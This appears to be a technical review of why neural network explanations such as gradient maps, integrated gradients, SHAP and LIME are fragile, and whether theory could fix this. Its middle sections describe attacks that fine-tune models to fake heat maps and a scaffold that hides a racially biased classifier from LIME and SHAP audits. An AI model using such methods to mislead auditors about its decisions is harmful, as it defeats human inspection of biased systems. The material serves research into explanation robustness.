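# Neural network opacity, fragile explanations, and whether theory could yield robust models

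## The argument and the ideas it uses

A trained neural network is opaque when people can read every number inside it but cannot say which features of an input its decisions depend on, or why training made them depend on those features. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that grew up around this problem, build methods that explain individual decisions. A typical method, applied to a chest X-ray, produces a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the diagnosis. Such explanations can be fragile. Adding a little noise to the image, or retraining the network from another random seed, may change the heat map a great deal without changing the diagnosis.

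A common argument is that this fragility comes from a lack of theory. On this view, nobody has a good mathematical account of how networks reach their decisions, and with one, engineers could build robust models that people could explain reliably. Testing this argument requires knowing what a network computes, what the explanation methods measure, and what "robust" means in each case.

### From an input to a decision

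A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parts. Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, a mathematical review of deep learning and its weak points, define it through two alternating operations. The input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses. Each layer multiplies its list by a matrix of weights A and adds a list of constants b, the biases. Between layers, a simple nonlinear function σ acts on every entry. A popular choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With L layers the whole network is

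Φ(x) = A_L σ(A_{L−1} σ(… σ(A_1 x + b_1) …) + b_{L−1}) + b_L

In a classification task the output holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the decision.

No engineer picks the weights by hand. Training starts from random values, runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error with a loss function ℒ and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write one such step, for a single weight, in essentially this form:

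w_i(new) = w_i(old) − ε · ∂ℒ/∂w_i

Here ε is the learning rate, the size of the nudge. Engineers then test the trained network on examples they kept out of training. How well it performs on new data from the same source is called its generalisation.

To compute the input gradient, one uses the same calculus but holds the weights fixed and differentiates the score f of the chosen class with respect to the input: ∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x_1, …, ∂f/∂x_d). Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if that feature increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. The gradient gives the slope only at x and doesn't show how the score behaves even a little further away.

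### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account of why a model gave an output. Most of the experiments on fragility concern feature attribution, in which every input feature gets a score for its part in the output. The gradient map is the simplest kind: it displays the input gradient as a picture. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a neutral baseline x′ such as a black image and averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

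IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called additive completeness here. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory. It switches features one at a time from absent to present, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over the possible orders. LIME runs the network on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

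Two other kinds of explanation do not score input features. Mechanistic interpretability looks for circuits, groups of internal components whose interaction produces a behaviour. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim as finding fine-grained causal mechanisms. Written reasons are sentences that a model outputs along with its answer, and they may not describe the computation that produced the answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a partial check in which the tester adds noise to the input and sees whether the label and the written reason become unstable at the same noise levels. If the label changes while the reason stays the same, the reason probably has little to do with the label. A faithful reason must pass this check, but passing falls well short of proving that a reason is faithful.

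Attribution methods can disagree even about a function that is fully understood. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x_1, x_2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients follows the straight line between these points, where x_1 is always the smaller number, and gives x_1 all the credit. The Shapley average behind SHAP instead raises the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second input is raised, so each input gets all the credit in one order and half on average. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

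In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the main attribution methods in a single framework and find that each depends on choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent, what baseline to compare with, and which nearby inputs count as local. Some of the disagreement between explanations therefore arises because the methods measure different things, and it would remain even if we understood the network perfectly.

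### Two kinds of opacity

Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds of opacity that people tend to conflate. Prediction opacity is ignorance of what patterns the finished model relies on. Learning opacity is ignorance of how the weights evolve during training and why training ends in one solution and not another.

*Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) describes a case that shows the difference. Some models for diagnosing pneumonia had learned to detect regions of the X-ray that indicated the hospital, such as a metal token that radiologists place in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, so this worked tolerably well, and the models scored 0.773 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models' users faced prediction opacity until somebody examined which regions the models were using. The question of why training led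 the models to use the token, when the lungs also carried information, is about learning.

Stein and Raidl argue that learning is opaque because training behaves like a complex system in nature, such as the weather. First, training is sensitive to the starting weights. Glorot and Bengio found in 2010 that, for one choice of σ, changing only the parameters of the distribution from which they drew the initial weights could shift test error by up to 12%. Second, training involves feedback, since each weight's update depends on all the other weights and then helps to change them. Third, training is sensitive to the data. In a 2017 experiment by Koh and Liang, an imperceptible change to one training image flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

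Neural networks are opaque even when nothing about them is secret. A researcher who has the code, data and settings has a complete and exact description of the training run and can repeat it, but she cannot predict, even roughly, how a change to them will alter the result before trying it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) makes the same distinction between opacity that comes from the complexity of a computation and opacity that comes from restricted access. If a company refuses to publish its weights, for example, it creates the second kind, which publishing them would remove.

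Stein and Raidl conclude only that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these features would change how networks learn. They show that fine-grained foresight is hard, but leave open that a coarser description of training could be tractable. They also expect progress on learning opacity to help with prediction opacity, since the model is a product of its training. That is plausible, but the link is weaker than it sounds. Somebody found the metal token without any theory of learning, and a theorist could know why training favours one broad class of solutions without knowing what a particular network picks up in a particular X-ray.

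### Stable and faithful are different properties

"Robust" has at least two meanings in this literature, and slipping from one to the other does a good deal of damage.

A model is robust if its prediction stays the same under small or irrelevant changes to the input. An adversarial example, an input that someone alters slightly to change the output, shows that the model is not robust. A robust explanation should barely change when changes to the input affect neither the prediction nor the grounds for it. This matters to users because they often assume that an explanation for one input also applies to others that look similar, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out. A third property, faithfulness, is agreement between the explanation and what the model actually computes.

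The words "and its grounds" matter because a model can reach the same answer on different grounds. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that first tests whether a certain feature is above or below 3. Two inputs that are identical except that the feature is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other go down different branches, where the tree may use different features even if it gives the same answer. In that case, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly between the two inputs, because a smooth one would be wrong about at least one of them.

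An explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by being stable but wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x no credit for the output, and the map stays at zero if the input shifts to 1.9 or 2.1. Yet x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Integrated gradients, with its baseline at 0, gives the right total by multiplying the change in input by the average gradient along the path, 2 × ½ = 1.

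A measure of stability therefore cannot replace a measure of truth. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that a method that gave the same explanation for every input would score perfectly on a standard stability metric, however absurd the explanation. The newer index in Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, has the same limit. It equals 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a small change, so a constant explanation has Δ = 0 and gets the maximum score of 1. Sengupta and colleagues accept this limit and offer the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness.

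*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. This may well be true as a tendency, since an explanation that is mostly noise is neither robust nor faithful. But the experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which trained models with extra guidance about where the relevant evidence lies, count against relying on it. One training objective made models more robust to shifts in a misleading shortcut but lowered the fidelity score of their explanations. The size of the effect may not generalize, because the setting was a controlled one with a known shortcut and the score itself depends on perturbing inputs. The result is still enough to show that one cannot infer faithfulness from robustness.

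### Schuster and Boge's two criteria

A stable explanation is not necessarily true. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, the philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025) propose two criteria that users should require an explanation to meet.

Explanatory robustness holds when different methods with the same goal give similar explanations of the same model or decision. If X(z) is one method's explanation of an input-output pair z and X̂(z) is another's, this means that d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε, where d measures distance and φ is a translation that makes the two explanations comparable. Explanation method robustness requires a single method to give similar explanations for similar cases: if d′(z_i, z_j) < ε, then d(X(z_i), X(z_j)) < δ. People set the tolerances ε and δ to suit the context.

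The second half of each criterion, which is easy to overlook, requires that different cases, as a rule, get different explanations. This rules out the constant explainer, and some real methods also fail it. Schuster and Boge cite a comparison in which several kinds of heat map looked strikingly similar whether the network was trained or untrained with random weights. They also cite a case from Rudin in which nearly the same heat map accompanied two radically different predictions.

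They hold that one must check each method for consistency before comparing methods. Agreement between methods is evidence only because tools with different flaws are unlikely to all produce the same artefact. If a tool's output varies erratically from one case to the next, its agreement with other tools on any given input may be a fluke, so it cannot provide this evidence. Consistency alone is not enough, because two consistent methods can contradict each other.

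The argument rests on the lack of a ground truth. For a real network, there is usually no independent record of which features a decision rested on, so an explanation can't be checked against one. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to evaluate attributions by experiment. If deleting the pixels with the highest attributions fails to lower the network's score, the cause may be the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural image left by the deletion. Schuster and Boge infer that consistency is in general the only available means of raising trust. Both criteria are then necessary conditions, and failing them is a reason for distrust. Schuster and Boge leave it to future experiments, in which the right explanation is known, to determine how strongly passing the criteria correlates with being correct.

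Agreement between explanation methods counts most when their errors are independent, but many methods share sources of error. SHAP and LIME, for example, both feed the network altered inputs unlike anything in its training data, so both can go wrong in the same way. A faithful method can also break the rule that similar cases get similar explanations. In the decision tree, inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 follow different branches even if they get the same output, so a faithful method explains them differently. Counting cases as similar only when the model treats them alike would fix this, but it requires already knowing part of what the explanation was meant to reveal. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) therefore treats instability as a defect or a desirable property, depending on its cause.

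### Three claims to test

The argument from missing theory breaks into three claims.

1. Explanations are fragile: they change sharply under changes that leave the decision as it was.
2. They are fragile because researchers lack a theory of how networks decide.
3. Such a theory could yield robust models and, with them, robust explanations.

There is a good deal of evidence that explanations are fragile. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) starts from the finding that small perturbations of an input can change its explanation without changing its classification, and notes that even random perturbations can change some explanations. Sengupta and colleagues report that explanations are unstable under disturbances common in practice, such as sensor noise, correlated features and minor model updates.

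Watson and colleagues retrained networks of the same design with a new random seed, a new order of the same data or a different dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). They then tested whether a simple classifier could tell which network an explanation came from. Their consistency score is 100% if the classifier does no better than guessing and 0% if it is always right. The neural networks averaged about 33%, while support vector machines, an older kind of model, reached 94%. A classifier can detect a slight difference if it is steady, so 33% does not mean that two thirds of each explanation changed.

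Watson and colleagues argue in the same paper that researchers' lack of understanding of how deep learning models work and generalise ultimately prevents them from fixing these problems. Hartmann and Richter likewise tie problems of interpretability and robustness to the lack of theoretical understanding. Neither paper tests this causal link. Explanations are fragile and theory is weak, but it does not follow that the weak theory causes the fragility.

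The hope that theory could make models robust predates the latest theories and models. *Visions in Theoretical Computer Science* (2021), the report of a 2020 workshop, says that a solid understanding of deep learning should let researchers overcome its drawbacks, including its lack of robustness. Hartmann and Richter write more cautiously that mathematical analysis might overcome the limitations at least in part. The claim has two steps, that theory can lead to robust models and that robust models would lead to robust explanations, and either could be false even if the other is true.

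Whether theory could yield robust models also depends on what one means by a theory. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lays out several partial theories with different gaps. Approximation theory describes how closely some network of a given kind can match a target function, but not whether training will find that network. Robustness theory bounds the risk under perturbation, but the bound depends on which perturbations one assumes.

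The second claim has three rivals, each of which would leave less for a theory to fix. First, the trained function may itself be unstable, like the tree that switches features at 3, so a faithful explanation must change too. Second, many different explanations may fit equally well. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) argues that finite data cannot settle which is right, and the Rashomon property, the existence of several equally accurate models that rely on different features, raises the same problem for the models themselves. Third, the obstacle may be complexity rather than missing access. Stein and Raidl hold this view, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) agree in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, though they are far more optimistic about what theory can do.

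## Experiments that change the explanation but not the prediction

Most of the evidence that explanations are fragile comes from a handful of experiments from 2017 to 2020, nearly all on image classifiers that are now old. These experiments found three faults, and a method can have any one of them without the others. An explanation is oversensitive if it changes when neither the prediction nor the basis for it has changed. It is insensitive if it stays the same when the model has changed drastically. It is open to manipulation if someone who controls the input or the model can push it towards an image they choose.

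### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took a compact image classifier called SqueezeNet and 512 photographs from the ImageNet collection that it classified correctly. For each photograph x they searched for a change δ that would

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel and the same predicted class.

Here I is the heat map and D measures how far it has moved. The search takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that raises D. One version reduces the importance of the pixels that originally had the most, another moves the map's centre of mass across the image, and a third concentrates importance in a region that the attacker picks. At ε = 8, on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a person cannot see the change to the image. In one example, the network still correctly labelled a picture as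 a trailer truck, but the heat map highlighted a cloud above the truck. The attack worked on gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack.

As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues also randomly added or subtracted ε at every pixel. For each of the three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average.

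They then attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by listing the training examples that mattered most to it. The model was a larger network, Inception v3, whose last layer they had trained on 1,000 pictures to tell roses from sunflowers. After a single attacking step with ε = 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. Random noise changed the influences much less, leaving a rank correlation of about 0.8. In one case the network became more confident in its sunflower prediction, but the training images ranked as most influential were now pink and red roses.

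Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than the explanation methods, because the slope of the score really is different at the altered image and the gradient map shows this correctly. If they are right, the maps for the original and altered images are both faithful, and it is a mistake to read either as an account of why this *kind* of picture gets this label. Dombrowski and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that an attacker can give an image almost any heat map, also attribute the fragility to the geometry of the network's function.

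### How far has a map moved?

The result depends a good deal on the measure. Suppose a method scores four features 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and after a small change to the input scores them 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The only change in the explanation is that the top two features have swapped places. The definition of Kendall's measure here follows *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024).

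| Measure | What it computes | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k overlap | Share of the k highest-scoring features that stay in the top k | 0 for k = 1, but 1 for k = 2 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | Correlation between the two orderings | 0.80 |
| Kendall's rank correlation | Share of feature pairs that keep their order | 0.83 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between the two lists of scores | 0.97 |
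| Euclidean distance | Length of the difference between the two lists | 0.14 |

Max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey list among the standard metrics, is the largest such distance over all inputs within a radius r of the original.

Top-k overlap is an especially strict measure for images. A 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000. An overlap of nearly 30% is well above that, though still a large loss. But if every bright speck in a fine-grained map moved by one pixel, the overlap could fall almost to zero even though the map would look the same to a person. Something like this seems to have happened with the random noise, since Ghorbani and colleagues report that it disturbed only local pockets of the maps and left their overall shape largely intact. The 30% figure is therefore weak evidence that ordinary noise misleads people.

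Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also object to the choice of inputs. The usual tests treat two images as similar if they look alike, and so fail to separate the faults of the explanation method from those of the network. When the researchers added random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel to a test image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies, and at 0.06 it misclassified 85%. They propose counting two inputs as similar only if the score of the predicted class is also close, |F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ, and they train a generative network to produce such inputs. On handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, their new measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order whether the network was well or badly trained, while an older sensitivity measure ranked them differently.

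The repair is only partial, because in their illustrations the score may still move by up to 5 units. A change of 5 units would change the odds of the predicted class about 148-fold if the other scores stayed fixed. Two inputs can also have equal scores for different reasons, as can happen with inputs on opposite sides of 3 in the decision tree that switches features there.

### A shift that the network cancels

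It is possible to rule out a change of grounds altogether. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with a constant m added to every image, and altered only the biases of the first layer:

b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm, so that wᵀ(x + m) + b₂ = wᵀx + b₁.

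The shift cancels before the first nonlinearity. Both networks have the same weights and gradients, and they produce the same output for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy.

Gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave different maps. For example, a one-pixel network f₁(x) = 2x with input x = 0.5 outputs 1, and gradient times input is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the data are shifted by −1, the pixel becomes −0.5 and the compensated network f₂(x) = 2x + 2 still outputs 1, but gradient times input is now 2 × (−0.5) = −1. Kindermans and colleagues then chose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

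Integrated gradients failed with an all-zero baseline and passed with the darkest pixel value as the baseline, but that version also failed when Kindermans and colleagues used a checkered pattern as the shift. The oversensitivity here comes from the convention for representing an empty image. When pixels run from 0 to 1, a baseline of zero is a black picture, and when they run from −1 to 0 it is a white one, so the method compares the digit with a different picture in each case. If the user adds the shift m to the baseline x′ as well as to the input x, then (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′ and the explanation stays the same.

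*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) reports a similar problem in measurements of a network's interior. It describes ways to rewrite a model's weights without changing the model's function. One common procedure estimates how many components are needed to describe the internal activations. In the cleanest version of the test, rewriting the weights changed this estimate in 1,141 of 1,200 cases.

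### Steering the explanation

An attacker who owns the model need not touch the input. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on the loss

ℒ = ℒ_classification + λ · ℒ_fooling.

The first term keeps the predictions accurate. The second rewards misleading heat maps, such as ones that always highlight the frame of the picture. The experiments targeted two explanation methods. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a late layer by their gradients to produce a coarse heat map. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer.

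Heo and colleagues tested each altered VGG19 on 10,000 validation images, using the explanation method it had been trained to fool. Depending on the goal, 81% to 99.9% of the maps met their threshold for being fooled. Across all three networks, the fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Unlike the attack on single photographs, it also worked on images the attacker had never seen. The fine-tuning did not always work. Swapping the explanations for "elephant" and "fire truck" succeeded in about 95% of cases for VGG19 with LRP but in at most 4% for DenseNet121. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was fooled only when top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses) fell by about 10 points.

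The fine-tuning might have changed what the networks relied on, in which case the new heat maps could be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this on one altered DenseNet121. When they disturbed pixels in the order of the original heat map, the scores of the original and altered networks fell almost identically. Following the new heat map lowered the scores less than picking pixels at random. Both networks received the same kind of unnatural images, so this is fairly convincing evidence that the altered network still relied on roughly the same parts of the image while its heat map highlighted others.

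Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did without gradients. They exploited the fact that the altered inputs behind LIME and SHAP often look unlike real data. A dishonest owner can therefore deploy

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f is the biased classifier and ψ a harmless one. In the experiments f was a single rule, such as predicting "high risk" for every African American defendant and "low risk" for everyone else. A random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees, learned to tell real records from altered ones.

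Slack and colleagues tested this attack on data covering 6,172 defendants from Florida, crime in 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the simplest version, which used one harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first instead of race or gender for every held-out case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. The attack was less effective overall against SHAP, displacing the sensitive feature from first place in 84% of cases for the defendants, 100% for the communities and 85% for the loans. With two decoys, the first two figures fell to 67% and 71%.

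Summaries of this work tend to omit that the disguise changed some predictions. The classifier disguised against LIME agreed with the biased one on every held-out case, but the one disguised against SHAP agreed on 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and only 75% of communities. The attack also depends on a random forest that spots the altered records. When it did this badly, race again ranked as the most important feature, which suggests that querying the model only on inputs that could pass for real ones would be a defence. The attack was still a research problem in 2025, when *SHLIME* set out to foil it.

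### Heat maps that ignore the network

An edge detector uses no neural network, yet the outline it produces from a photograph of a bird looks much like some published explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how many explanation methods have this fault. They took Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing, and replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output down. If a map explains what the network has learned, replacing the weights should destroy the map's structure.

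Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, hardly did. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird survived several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation calculated with signs included fell to zero almost immediately.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. Such networks do no better than guessing on new images, but their integrated-gradients maps still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst might mistake them for legitimate explanations.

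Later work has limited these findings. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so saliency maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. They built tasks in which only a known part of the image determines the label. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. So the method responds to what a network has learned, at least when the label depends on only part of the image.

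Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly by structural similarity, which depends on how the brightness of two patches varies together. Patches of pure noise do not vary together, so a method that produced random maps would get an excellent result. Second, some similarity between the maps before and after randomisation is correct. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g the upper ones. If φ does not respond to some patch of lake or grass, the output cannot depend on that patch, whatever g is, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after g is randomised.

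Together, these objections leave the test with a modest use. Nobody disputes that a method is useless as an explanation if its maps never depend on the network, on any task, but ranking methods by how much their maps change is worth little. Researchers have since run the test on vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and let the patches exchange information. The maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) and *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) changed clearly as the weights were randomized. This is a better result than maps that stay the same, but maps of pure noise would also have changed.

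### Fragility without an attacker

An attack searches for the worst case. A successful attack proves that some small change to the input alters the explanation but not the prediction, but it doesn't show how often a camera or scanner would produce such a change. Estimating that requires testing random changes, and the recent results are mixed.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) applied 13 attribution methods to eight image networks, seven of them transformers or close relatives, and made three small random changes to each of 1,000 images. It reports max-sensitivity, where a lower score means a more stable explanation. Gradient maps scored 0.77 on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and 2.69 on the transformer ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM scored 0.27 and 1.94 on the same two networks, but 0.20 on another transformer, Swin-B. A method's stability on one network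 is therefore a poor guide to its stability on another. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) also describes producing stable, high-resolution maps for vision transformers as an unsolved problem.

A few images with enormous values also make some of the averages misleading. They raised the average to 17.2 for a variant of Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 and to 73.5 for a variant of the gradient map on Swin-B, so the typical image for those pairs is much steadier than the average implies. The steadiest result, 0.09, came from attention rollout, which multiplies together the attention weights between patches. This method does not use the predicted class, so its map is the same whichever class one wants explained. The map's peak fell within a box around the object 64% of the time, against 61% for a point chosen at random.

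Explanations can also remain stable under heavy noise. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested two large models of brain recordings with noise at least as strong as the signal, and kept only the recordings that the models still classified correctly. The heat maps spread out in two tasks about movement and barely changed in one about the eyes. However, these are averages over many recordings, and individual maps may vary even when the average does not. Experiments on images, tables and brain signals also don't settle how explanations of language models behave.

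Whether fragility comes from a lack of theory is harder to test by experiment. A direct test would vary how well people understand a model and hold everything else fixed, and none of these studies does that. Two of them come close by accident. Slack and colleagues wrote the biased rule themselves, in one line, and LIME still identified the wrong feature. Kindermans and colleagues knew that their two networks differed only by a constant that cancels out, and the heat maps still differed. Ignorance of how the model decides did not cause the fragility in either case.

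## Proofs of why small changes move explanations

Several proofs show how a heat map can change a great deal while the prediction stays the same, and none of them assumes that the model is poorly understood. A network's output can bend so sharply that its slope differs between neighbouring inputs. The training data can also leave part of the slope undetermined, so that equally accurate models have different slopes. Most of these proofs concern explanations built from the input gradient, which are the easiest to analyse with calculus.

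### Sharp bends in the output

Most of the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues only pushed a heat map away from its starting point. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set themselves a harder goal, which was to give an image a complete heat map chosen in advance. For an image x and a target map hᵗ, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

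ℒ = ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here g is the network's output, h is the heat map, and γ sets how strongly the search holds the output fixed. The search has to know how the heat map responds to changes in the image, and for a gradient map this is a second derivative of the network. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, and the search gets no guidance. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran the search with a rounded version of ReLU,

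softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^{βz}),

which follows ReLU closely when β is large. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

Researchers attacked six explanation methods on a pre-trained VGG-16 network, using 100 ImageNet pictures per method. In each run, they picked two pictures at random and altered one so that its explanation map would match the other's. In one example, the altered picture of a dog looked almost unchanged but received the heat map of a cat picture. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other network designs.

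Since the output hardly changes, the original and altered images lie on practically the same surface of equal output, S = {x : g(x) = c}. This surface is like a contour line on a map. The gradient always points straight across the contour, so if the gradient turns a long way during a short walk along the contour, the contour must bend sharply. Curvature measures how sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a softplus network and the normalised gradient n(x) = ∇g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖,

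‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

where λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface near p, d is the length of the shortest path between the two points along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The second derivative of softplus never exceeds β/4, which limits the second derivatives of the whole network to β times a constant. Dividing them by the length of the gradient gives the curvature, so the proof needs the gradient to stay above some minimum length. Adding up the turning along the path then gives the first inequality. A smaller β lowers the ceiling on how far the explanation can move. With ReLU, the limit of ever larger β, there is no ceiling, because the contours have corners.

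A function with two inputs is enough to show this. Take g(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The points (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are 0.014 apart and both give the output 1, but the gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The contour for output 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the two points lie on either side of it. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds the corner:

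| Version of the function | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Output at both points | Gradient at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.69 | (0.73, 0.27) |
| softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 1.06 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 1.00 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | (1, 0) |

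At β = 1 the largest curvature is 0.71, so by the theorem the normalised gradient can move by at most 0.71 × 0.014 ≈ 0.01, and it does move by about that much. The gradient goes from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025), so the two features still swap ranks, and a measure based only on the top feature would show a complete change.

People completely understand max(x₁, x₂), and both of its gradients are correct, since a slight change to the smaller input does not affect the output. Its explanation can still be fragile, which rules out the strong form of the argument from missing theory, that explanations are fragile only because nobody understands the model. A lack of understanding might still make explanations more fragile in large networks.

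How far the explanation moves also depends on the method. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1), just as the plain gradient does, because the larger input stays larger along the whole straight path. The Shapley average behind SHAP moves only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). Proofs about methods like SHAP rest on a weaker condition. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of theory by Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), describes bounds for methods that remove features and measure the effect on the output, including Shapley values. These bounds depend on the choice of baseline, the way the method averages, and the model's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change. The max function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so its output never changes by more than its input does, even where its slope jumps.

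The curvature theorem gives only an upper bound on how much an explanation can change. Because C grows with the sizes of the weights multiplied across layers, the bound for a deep network may be far above any change that actually occurs. A smooth activation function therefore doesn't guarantee stable maps. Nishankar and colleagues found gradient maps less stable on ViT-B/16, which has a smooth activation function, than on ResNet-50, which uses ReLU. The theorem also permits a large change, even when the curvature is modest, if two images that differ very little are far apart along the surface.

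In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) derive a similar bound for the raw gradient, but only for a single-layer model f(x) = H(w·x). When the input changes from x to x′, the gradient changes by at most sup|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖. The gradient in this model is always a multiple of w, so a small change to the input can stretch, shrink or reverse it but cannot change the relative sizes of its entries. The bound is a reason to try training methods that reduce curvature, though it doesn't show that they will work in deep networks.

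### Directions that the data leave free

Curvature explains why one model's explanation changes from one input to the next, but not why two models that agree on every tested input can have different explanations of the same input.

Real photographs fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel arrangements. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proved that for any classifier with bounded slopes and almost any target explanation, there is another classifier that gives the same output at every point of the manifold but whose gradient map roughly matches the target. Both classifiers therefore make the same errors on training, validation and test data. If the manifold has d dimensions and the input has D features, the mean squared error between the new map and the target is at most d/D, once both are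 on a common scale.

The proof splits the directions from a data point into two groups. The model's outputs on the data fix its slope in the d directions along the manifold, but leave it free in the other D − d directions, which lead away from the data. For images, the free directions are the great majority. However, an average over all pixels is a poor measure of how well a map matches a target made of a few bright specks, since a map that missed them entirely could still have a tiny mean squared error.

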